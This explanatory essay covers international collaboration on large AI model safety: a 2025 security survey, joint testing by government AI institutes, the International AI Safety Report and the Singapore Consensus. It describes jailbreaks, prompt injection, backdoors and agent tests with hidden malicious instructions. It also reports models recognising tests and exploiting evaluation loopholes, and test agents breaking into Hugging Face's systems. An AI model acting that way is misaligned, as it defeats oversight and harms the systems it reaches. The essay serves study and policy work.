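# The call for collective effort and international collaboration on large model safety

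## What the survey asks for and why

*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on AI models, ends with a call for collective effort and international collaboration on large model safety. The survey reviews several hundred papers about making AI models fail and preventing such failures, then lists things that researchers, companies and governments should do together. Xingjun Ma of Fudan University in Shanghai designed the survey and wrote the chapter that contains the call. His co-authors, more than forty of them, approved the final text.

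A large model is an AI model trained on a very large dataset and then adapted to many tasks. Chatbots, image generators and software agents run on large models. Attack research looks for ways to make such a model fail or cause harm, and defence research for ways to prevent, detect or limit those failures. The most familiar attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have stopped, such as helping to plan a robbery.

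Researchers can study open-weight models much more closely than closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (its weights), run the model, inspect its internals and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so outsiders can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

### The survey and its authors

Ma and colleagues cover six types of model:

- vision foundation models, which analyse images;
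- large language models;
- vision-language pre-training models, which learn to match images with text;
- vision-language models, which take in both and answer in text;
- diffusion models, which generate images and video;
- agents, which use a large model to plan and then act through tools such as a web browser.

The survey sorts attacks on large models into ten types. Adversarial attacks alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and a backdoor plants a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour later. Besides jailbreaks, the survey lists prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Energy-latency attacks make a model waste computation. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, data extraction recovers the data itself, and model extraction copies the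 model. The tenth type covers attacks that apply only to agents.

Ma and colleagues posted the first preprint on 2 February 2025. They published the journal version in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* on 15 September 2025, under a longer title that also names agents, and revised the preprint again in April 2026. The most recent references are from July 2025, so even the latest version describes the field as of mid-2025.

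The survey is itself an international collaboration. Of the journal version's 48 authors, 17 list an institution in mainland China (13 of them Fudan) and three list one in Hong Kong. Eight work in Australia, seven in Singapore, seven in the United States, and the rest in the United Arab Emirates, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and Germany. Nearly all are academics, though two work for companies, ByteDance and Sea AI Lab. None works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or for an AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests advanced models), so most of the people making the demands are not in a position to grant them.

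### The four demands

Ma and colleagues first call for more research on defences. They describe current work as "heavily skewed toward attack strategies" and worry that attacks are improving faster than safeguards. They want researchers who study attacks to work on countermeasures too, and they want new defences to build on existing ones in layers, so that protection accumulates. They concede that this is hard because existing defences differ so much. In the later text, they call the goal a "super safety" framework, which the research community would build together, but they do not describe its design.

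Ma and colleagues also want providers of closed commercial models to offer a dedicated safety API. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The safety API would let researchers run hostile tests on a commercial model without disturbing the service to ordinary customers. Earlier in the chapter, they explain that commercial services often put filters in front of the model to block malicious inputs. A researcher who runs a standard set of attacks through the public service may therefore be testing the filter, and learn little about how the model would behave if an attack got past it.

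That request is sensible, but the survey leaves out almost everything that would make it work. It does not specify whether the provider would switch its filters off for testers, who would qualify as a researcher, or whether the provider could veto publication. A company could therefore offer something by this name that gave testers no more than they already had.

Ma and colleagues also call for open-source platforms, which are shared software libraries with which anyone could run attacks, try out defences and compare results. These would address their complaint that most safety tests use fixed, public sets of questions. Both developers and attackers can see those questions, and a model may score well on them without being robust to anything new. They suggest that test designers publish only the "seeds" of a test, together with a procedure for generating fresh cases. Somebody would have to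 maintain such a system for years, and they do not say who would do this.

Global collaboration is the broadest demand, and Ma and colleagues break it into five initiatives. International alliances would share findings, coordinate safety assessments and develop common benchmarks that allow for regional needs and values. Sharing data securely across borders would let researchers test models in a wider range of situations. Universities, companies and governments would run joint research programmes, and international competitions would draw talented people to long-term safety problems.

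The fifth initiative changed between versions. In the early 2025 text it was "policy and regulatory harmonization", which meant aligning the safety rules of different countries. In the later text it is "policy and regulatory implementation", which calls for specialised AI agents that would automatically audit models for compliance with the applicable rules. This is a considerable retreat from diplomacy into engineering. A research group can start building an auditing agent without the agreement between governments that harmonisation requires, but such an agent would not reconcile conflicting rules.

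Ma and colleagues don't attach a budget, a deadline or a responsible body to any of the four demands. They address "researchers, practitioners, and policymakers" in general and name no existing institution that might take on the work. This is normal for the closing section of a technical survey, but it makes it hard to show that the call has failed, since almost any shared tool or international meeting could count as partial fulfilment.

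### What the paper count shows

The main evidence for the first demand is a count. About 60% of the papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed study attacks and about 40% study defences. The first version covered 390 technical papers, which gives roughly 234 on attacks and 156 on defences. The later text covers 574, or roughly 344 and 230. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the authors added about 110 attack papers and 74 defence papers, so the ratio held while the collection grew by nearly half. (The percentages are rounded, and a drift of a point or two would not show.)

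The figure of 706 papers in the preprint's listing counts every entry in the reference list, including 132 background works. Among these are the GPT-4 technical report, a 1991 paper on neural network design and a history of a technique in linear algebra.

SourcePulse's *Awesome-Large-Model-Safety*, a short online summary of the survey's companion repository, says the team found papers by keyword search and then filtered them by hand. This method finds published work that uses the expected terms, so the count leaves out defensive work that companies keep in-house. Companies have more reason to keep a working defence private than academics have to keep an attack private.

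Three attack papers for every two defence papers is a milder imbalance than "heavily skewed" suggests. It is steeper in some areas, such as embodied agents (robots and simulated bodies controlled by a large model), where Ma and colleagues list 13 attacks and only four defences. But five of those 13 are labelled "red teaming" (probing a system for weaknesses), and several of the five are closer to diagnostic tests than to attacks. EAI, for example, splits a robot's decision-making into four stages and measures the errors at each, and HASARD is a set of environments for testing spatial understanding. If none of the five counted as attacks, there would be eight attacks to four defences, so the size of the imbalance depends a good deal on how papers are classified.

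A deeper problem with using paper counts to argue for more defence research is that the right ratio of defence to attack papers is unknown and need not be one to one. A single defence might stop a whole family of attacks, so a field with many attack papers and few defence papers could be healthy. But because an attacker needs only one weakness, defenders have to cover them all, and even a majority of defence papers might be too few.

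Attack papers also help researchers build defences. A few pages before the call, Ma and colleagues describe attacks as diagnostic tools and urge researchers to ask why each new attack works and whether other models share the weakness. X-Teaming, which they list in both the attack and defence columns of their table, introduces a method for jailbreaking models over several turns of conversation. It also releases XGuard-Train, a collection of 30,000 jailbreaks for training models to resist them. Published defences can fail, as the survey shows with AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which coding agents read defence papers, reproduce the code and then break a variety of the defences.

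The weaknesses Ma and colleagues report in existing defences make a better case for the demand, because they would be reasons to want better defences even if the count had come out the other way round. Many defences work for only one kind of model, and many need access to the model's internals, which a defender may not have in practice. Some require retraining that is too expensive to repeat whenever a new attack appears. Few try to deter or mislead an attacker in advance, and few include a detector for attacks under way. Even well-aligned models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 remain open to advanced attacks despite safety alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model's aims match human values.

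### Why anyone would need to cooperate

Ma and colleagues say little about why safety work should need an international effort, beyond observing that the problem crosses borders and that cooperation would be more efficient. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sets out the fuller argument, which comes from economics, along with its weaknesses. Their group includes researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI.

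A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting. A stable climate is the usual example. A fish stock in the open ocean is non-excludable but rivalrous, while a satellite network is non-rivalrous but its owner can exclude people. Knowledge of how to make a model safe seems to be a public good once somebody has published it.

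Whoever develops a defence pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a defence costs 10 units to develop and would be worth 3 to each of ten companies. It would create 30 units of value in total, but no single company will develop it, because that company would spend 10 to gain 3. Each does better by waiting for another to pay. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries, which would all be better off if they all invested in safety. They add that rivalry makes the problem worse, since a government may hold back on safety because it fears that a competitor will put the same money into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

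If this is right, goodwill will not be enough, and somebody has to pool the costs or bind the parties to an agreement. The kind of pooling needed depends on the good being provided. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish cases where contributions add up, such as a common standard for assessing safety, from cases where one breakthrough serves everybody, such as a new method for proving that a system behaves correctly. In a third group, the worst performer determines everyone's level of safety, because unsafe development anywhere creates risk everywhere. The call mixes these cases together. A breakthrough in defence could come from one well-funded laboratory, so money for it should go where the talent is. Common benchmarks need many participants, and protection against the weakest link needs the participation of countries that currently have little capacity to test models.

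Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced models may find it easier to shirk theirs. Companies that must share their safety advances may also invest less in making them. On the other hand, a large enough actor may gain so much from safety that it pays for it alone, in which case under-supply is not inevitable.

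The most awkward limit on sharing knowledge is that some safety work also makes models more capable. Research into how a model reaches its answers can improve oversight, but it can equally help somebody build a more powerful system. States in strategic competition will hesitate to share such work. Monitoring tools, test protocols and procedures for responding to incidents are easier to separate from capabilities, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that sharing begin with this kind of work. Providers can also restrict access to many of the tools, even where they cannot exclude anyone from the safety the tools produce. The provider of a safety API, for example, decides who can use it. Each company could also open such an API by itself, without a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues warn against spending effort on international agreements for measures that a single organisation can carry out.

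The public-good argument also does not explain the imbalance that worries Ma and colleagues, three attack papers for every two on defences. Published attacks and defences are equally free to use, including by people who want to misuse the attacks, so free-riding would lead to too little published safety research of both kinds. The imbalance must have other causes, perhaps that a successful attack is easier to demonstrate than a defence that holds against everything.

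International work was under way before the survey appeared. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 (renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, here "the Network"), and the first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, days before the preprint. Blomquist and colleagues list several similar appeals from 2024. In September, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice asked for shared safety and verification measures, and signatories of the Manhattan Declaration asked for a common scientific understanding of AI. A United Nations advisory body also published recommendations that year. Joint tests and reports after February 2025 may match what Ma and colleagues asked for, but most continue efforts that others had already begun.

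## How government institutes test models together

AI safety institutes test advanced models for their governments and look for better ways to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at a summit that Britain hosted. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. A year later, ten members launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had also been candidates, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

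The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the Network as a forum for technical bodies and lists four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and including countries at every level of development. The Network has no regulatory power, so it can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

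### How the institutes get access to models

An institute generally needs the developer's agreement to get special access to a closed model. The US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

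This is close to the safety API that Ma and colleagues want, since testers can study the model without the filters in front of it. But the access goes to a government body, on terms each company has accepted. The wider American rules are also hard to inspect. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the text had not been released.

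The joint exercises have mostly avoided the access problem by using open-weight models. This makes the exercises easier to run but means they reveal little about the newest closed models before release.

### Why three institutes got three results

In October and November 2024, a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes showed how easily institutes can get different results from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore.

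The teams then exchanged code and read one another's transcripts. They found that their software extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A reading-comprehension test produced a wider gap, which came from differences in prompting rather than a bug. The US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. All three scores were legitimate, but they measured different things about the model. A government using such a test to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold could reach a different conclusion depending on how much work its testers had put into the prompt.

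### Testing agents in nine languages

Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers an exercise on how test results vary by language. The Network then tested agents and published the first results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Nine of the ten members took part. The US did not, although the testers used its version of one cybersecurity benchmark.

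Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, plus ten that Kenya wrote. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent jobs that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. A third group were ordinary requests that carried a hidden risk, such as posting several tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not move real money or data.

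The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore then ran two unnamed models as agents, once in each language: a larger closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Human annotators read each agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and marked the attempt as a pass or a fail. Two more models marked the same attempts, to see whether an AI judge could do the annotators' job.

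When the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse outright to pass. When the user's request was innocent but the agent met a hidden instruction, it had to ignore or reject that instruction, and refusing the user's request counted as a failure. Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average, with scores from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, with scores from 14% to 35%. The best scores for any model and type of task were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The models and tasks had changed between the exercises, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

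These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. Canada's team found that Model B scored eight percentage points higher on leaks in Farsi than in English, probably because it was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expects such models to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Incompetence could also lower a score, because an agent that failed to operate its tools could fail an innocent task without doing any harm. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in this kind of failure. So Model A's 46% pass rate does not mean it behaved dangerously in the other 54% of cases.

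People also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. Because different institutes annotated different languages, some of the apparent differences between languages may come from differences between annotators. The AI judges disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. For example, some judges passed agents that had started a harmful job and then paused to ask a question.

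Britain led a separate set of tests on hacking. The British, EU and Australian teams gave two open-weight models, E and F, puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. They used 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle. The teams then changed one setting at a time, and most changes had little effect. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), added almost no successes.

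Faults in the tests affected the results more than many of the settings did. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The report is also inconsistent about the effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised. In the detailed analysis, raising it hurt Model E's performance and left Model F largely unaffected. The list of lessons reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The detailed version is probably right, because it shows Model E's average score falling by about 39% as the temperature rose. The advice to tune this setting separately for each model holds either way.

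### From San Diego to written guidance

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025 to work out what its members agreed on. UK AISI published the results in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report enough for others to repeat the work, check for errors even when money is short, and consider different languages and cultures. Much of this follows directly from problems in the exercises.

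The open questions are harder:

- whether a test needs an explicit theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm;
- what evaluators should do first when resources are limited;
- what they should keep secret;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

Individual members have since offered answers to some of these questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a French proposal to start with light tests and establish beforehand which decision the results will inform. Canada favours as much transparency as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or jailbreak a model.

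Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It tells them to decide why they are running a test, define exactly what they want to measure, and justify their choice of benchmark. They should also check whether the best models already score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish between them, and whether the questions may have been in a model's training data.

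To make results comparable, the guidance recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also use identical prompts depends on their purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may lead them to underestimate another. This advice would have helped in the pilot, where the institutes put different amounts of effort into their prompts.

Getting a model's best performance carries a risk of its own. If evaluators adjust a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, and then report the score on those same questions, they will overstate its ability. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with a handful, typically two to five, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at that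 last set while tuning. (The percentages are a rule of thumb, and matter less when there are plenty of questions.)

Under the guidance, evaluators should also keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any AI judge. They should record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, whether safeguards were on, and every relevant setting, including those they tried and discarded. They should read the transcripts too, since a model may cheat, misread the instructions or behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested.

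This advice is sensible, but it covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that use existing questions. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which the founding statement gave as an example of the guidance the Network would develop. Members plan to work on agents next. The guidance does not yet cover the topics most useful for the attack and defence research that Ma and colleagues want.

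### Dropping "safety" from the name

The San Diego meeting also confirmed the Network's new name, which drops the word "safety". MLex highlighted the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The change could be criticised as a retreat from safety by governments, and the official language gives that criticism some support. The founding statement referred to understanding risks and minimising harm. The British announcement of the change, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the old name and refers instead to public trust, adoption, jobs and business growth.

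The members said the new name reflected their long-term priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with AI. This is also plausible, because under the old name the pilot had tested school mathematics and reading comprehension, and all three exercises had been mainly about method. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names by June 2025.

Later events fit the members' account better, but they don't fully answer the criticism. The Network did produce the measurement guidance it had promised. Before the change, however, it had run three joint exercises in under a year, the last on fraud, leaks and hacking, and since then its main joint products have been documents about technique. One example in the guidance concerns the accuracy of a hiring application. Better measurement can serve safety, but it can equally help a company choose a product,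 and the Network now considers both uses.

### What the Network can't do

China is not a member of the Network. Its nearest counterpart to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and brings together existing research institutions. Chinese researchers took part in the Singapore Consensus, a shared research agenda. But the Network has no Chinese institute to compare results with, even though it has tested agents in Mandarin. China's absence is a serious gap if the least careful developer can put everybody at risk, as Blomquist and colleagues argue for some kinds of safety.

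NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American announcement of the February agreement, says that US participation is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British announcement of the network's change of name states no such aim, so even members that agree on how to run a test have different reasons for running it.

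The institutes also differ in mandate and capacity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility, so the EU, unlike the Network as a whole, has a way to make good testing methods an obligation for developers. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about its independence after officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. In the agent exercise, Singapore ran all the main language tests and only three members ran the hacking tests, which suggests that testing capacity is uneven, though dividing the work was also efficient.

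A single institute can sometimes go further alone. The US has agreements to test closed models before release, whereas the hacking tests in the joint exercise used two models that were already public. The UK found in a separate study that hacking agents had more successes with larger compute budgets, whereas the joint exercise found almost no gain from a larger token limit. The two results are compatible, since Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens. But anyone relying on the joint result alone could have set the budget too low and underestimated a newer model.

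Much of the Network's guidance also builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, which spreads one member's work to the others. The joint work is most valuable where no member could easily do it alone. Testing agents in nine languages required fluent speakers to translate the tasks and judge the results, and Canada's Farsi annotators worked out that a less capable model could get a better safety score.

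## International reports and shared research agendas

Ma and colleagues want international alliances to share findings and joint programmes to work on common problems. Two regularly updated documents come closest to this. The International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them, and makes no policy recommendations. The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda listing the technical problems that its contributors think most need work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus.

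### Who writes the Report and who backs it

The governments that met at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to the Office of the Report's Chair, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025.

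Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers to the second edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The advisers comment on drafts but have no veto. A team of more than 30 independent writers decides which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. Reviewers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment.

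A government can therefore back the Report without endorsing anything in it. This probably explains how China, Ukraine, Israel and Saudi Arabia can all support the same document, but it also means their support commits them to very little.

The United States declined to back the final version of the second edition in 2026, as Bengio confirmed, though the first edition had named the US Department of Commerce. American officials had commented on earlier drafts and gave no public reason for withholding support. The scientific loss was small because American researchers and companies still contributed, but the political loss was larger because the US government has more influence than any other over the leading developers.

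Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun to publish shorter "Key Updates" between editions because each edition dates quickly. The first update, in October 2025, covered new developments in AI's capabilities. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

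According to the second edition, AI agents can reliably complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. A UN panel later estimated that the length of such tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour would grow to between 100 minutes and four hours within a year.

### What the Report found about safeguards

In the Report, Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards as improving but still limited. Attackers find it harder than before to get harmful outputs from a model, but they sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The Report recommends defence in depth, layering several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Ma and colleagues had asked for defences that similarly build on one another.

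In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. According to a release on the second update from the International AI Safety Report, the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled, but their effectiveness in practice was uncertain. Most of the measures remain voluntary.

The findings on testing are more worrying because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release. Even when a model does neither, its test results may be a poor predictor of its real-world behaviour, so the institutes in the Network could agree on a model's score and still misjudge its risk.

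Much of the other evidence is limited. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but nobody has systematic data on how often this happens or how much harm it does. Researchers don't know whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, or how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops people from making biological weapons with a model's help. The evidence on risks that depend on future capabilities comes largely from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

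Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better synthesis of published work can only partly resolve this, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information and the Report's writers cannot require them to share it.

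### From a meeting in Singapore to a research agenda

On 18 and 19 May 2026, Singapore hosted its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The Consensus began as a draft based on the Report and other lists of research priorities. The draft went to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending, and was revised over several rounds of written and face-to-face comments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

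The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The previous year, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) listed contributors from Chinese universities and research laboratories, but none from a large Chinese technology company. It also stated that the contributors' views were their own and not necessarily those of their employers. A contributor's name on the list is evidence that the expert took part, but much weaker evidence that their company will act.

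The 2026 agenda has four areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. One problem is how to build a secure testing facility in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see which tests the evaluator runs.
- **Development** covers work before release: specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result. Much of the defence research that Ma and colleagues want belongs here, including training models to resist jailbreaks.
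- **Control** covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Researchers want to know, for example, whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it actually reached a decision.
- **Societal resilience** covers preparation for the failures that get through, such as faster repair of vulnerable software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared reporting of incidents.

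In 2025, resilience was a subsection of control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more attention to models that recognise when they are being tested, and to developers' use of AI to supervise other AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

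The consensus is partial because the contributors largely agree that these problems matter but disagree about which should come first, as the conclusion acknowledges. The text marks some work as urgent but doesn't rank the whole list, so a funding agency with money for three projects would still have to choose among dozens of topics.

### Where rivals' interests overlap

In the Consensus, Bengio and colleagues argue that safety research is often an "area of mutual interest", even for competing companies or countries. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. An accident with one company's product can damage trust in its competitors' products too.

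Their examples are more persuasive than the general claim. Filters that remove child sexual abuse material or bioweapon protocols from training data are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having that content in its data. Developers could pool reports of serious incidents, as aircraft makers pool accident data. They could also agree on risk thresholds, the test results at which a developer must act. Features built into computer chips might let a company prove what it is running, and on what scale, without exposing its trade secrets. This would require both sides to trust the hardware, which would be difficult for governments that suspect each other of spying.

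The definition has weakened since the first edition. In 2025, Song and colleagues defined these areas as research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 definition refers to work on which developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating". A company may see little risk in a project and still have no reason to pay for it, so low risk doesn't solve the free-rider problem that Blomquist and colleagues described.

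The contributors exclude sensitive intellectual property. Another limit, which Blomquist and colleagues pointed out, is that some safety work makes models more capable. Their example is scalable oversight, research into how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones, which could also help a developer build a model that people can no longer monitor reliably. Some cybersecurity research has a similar problem because attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find weaknesses. These problems are among the most important on the agenda, so the argument from mutual interest is weakest in areas where cooperation would matter a great deal.

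### What has followed from agreement

The Report's clearest effects are on law. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarised a July discussion among AI governance specialists in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. According to their summary, California's AI incident reporting rules draw partly on the Report. Participants also noted that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and shape how China tracks those risks. Sharing categories is a modest achievement that makes it easier for two governments to compare their findings.

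The effects on funding and joint projects are harder to trace. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Consensus will inform research funding, but the main text of the 2026 edition attributes no fund, joint laboratory or technical standard to the 2025 edition. This doesn't prove failure, because funders may use a research agenda without saying so, and the 2026 edition was only five months old in December 2026.

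In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models, which resembles what the contributors to the Consensus want. Two of the academy's staff had been among those contributors. The timing makes a connection possible, but Tanner and colleagues, who describe the initiative, don't report one.

Bengio and colleagues doubt that research is the main thing missing. They judge in the executive summary that "many" recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, but in the body they write only that established methods, such as careful instructions, further training, hostile testing and monitoring, "likely" could have prevented "some" incidents. They give no count, so the true share is unknown.

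Some commercial services lacked effective safeguards against sexual deepfakes, although they could have blocked requests to undress people in photographs. For image-based abuse in general, the writers consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. They want stronger incentives, more accountability and better reporting by developers.

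This affects the first demand that Ma and colleagues make, because more research on defences will do less good if companies leave known defences unused. The research is still worth doing, since jailbreaks defeat even the best available safeguards. But a shared research agenda can solve only part of the problem, and governments would have to deal with much of the rest.

### Politics among states

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a three-year remit. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven fields, from AI science to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Report's second edition had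 a narrower scope than its first, partly to avoid duplicating this broader work. The UN panel's chairs also decided against making policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, specialists saw the Report and the UN panel converging on the same risks. That is encouraging, but Bengio leads both groups and the Consensus used the Report as a starting point, so the three documents are not independent confirmations.

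In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) disputes the neutrality of the UN panel's account, criticising its definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems. He fears that policies built on the definition will overlook those people's responsibility. The criticism matters because lawmakers can adopt a definition even when the scientists who wrote it made no recommendations.

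In September 2026, the UN panel published its first brief on a single topic, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio identified three conditions behind the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Seven months earlier, the Report had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control with no clear way back. The incident makes that judgement look much less reassuring, though it doesn't strictly refute it, since people did stop the incident.

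Governments consulted before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, gave priority to helping countries with little AI capacity, while most other groups gave priority to safety. The panel will publish its next annual report before the dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

The United States opposes global governance of AI. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to see AI as an opportunity and not mainly as something to restrict (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, some twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the US did not join them (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). China is more open to oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed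 for AI?*, 2026).

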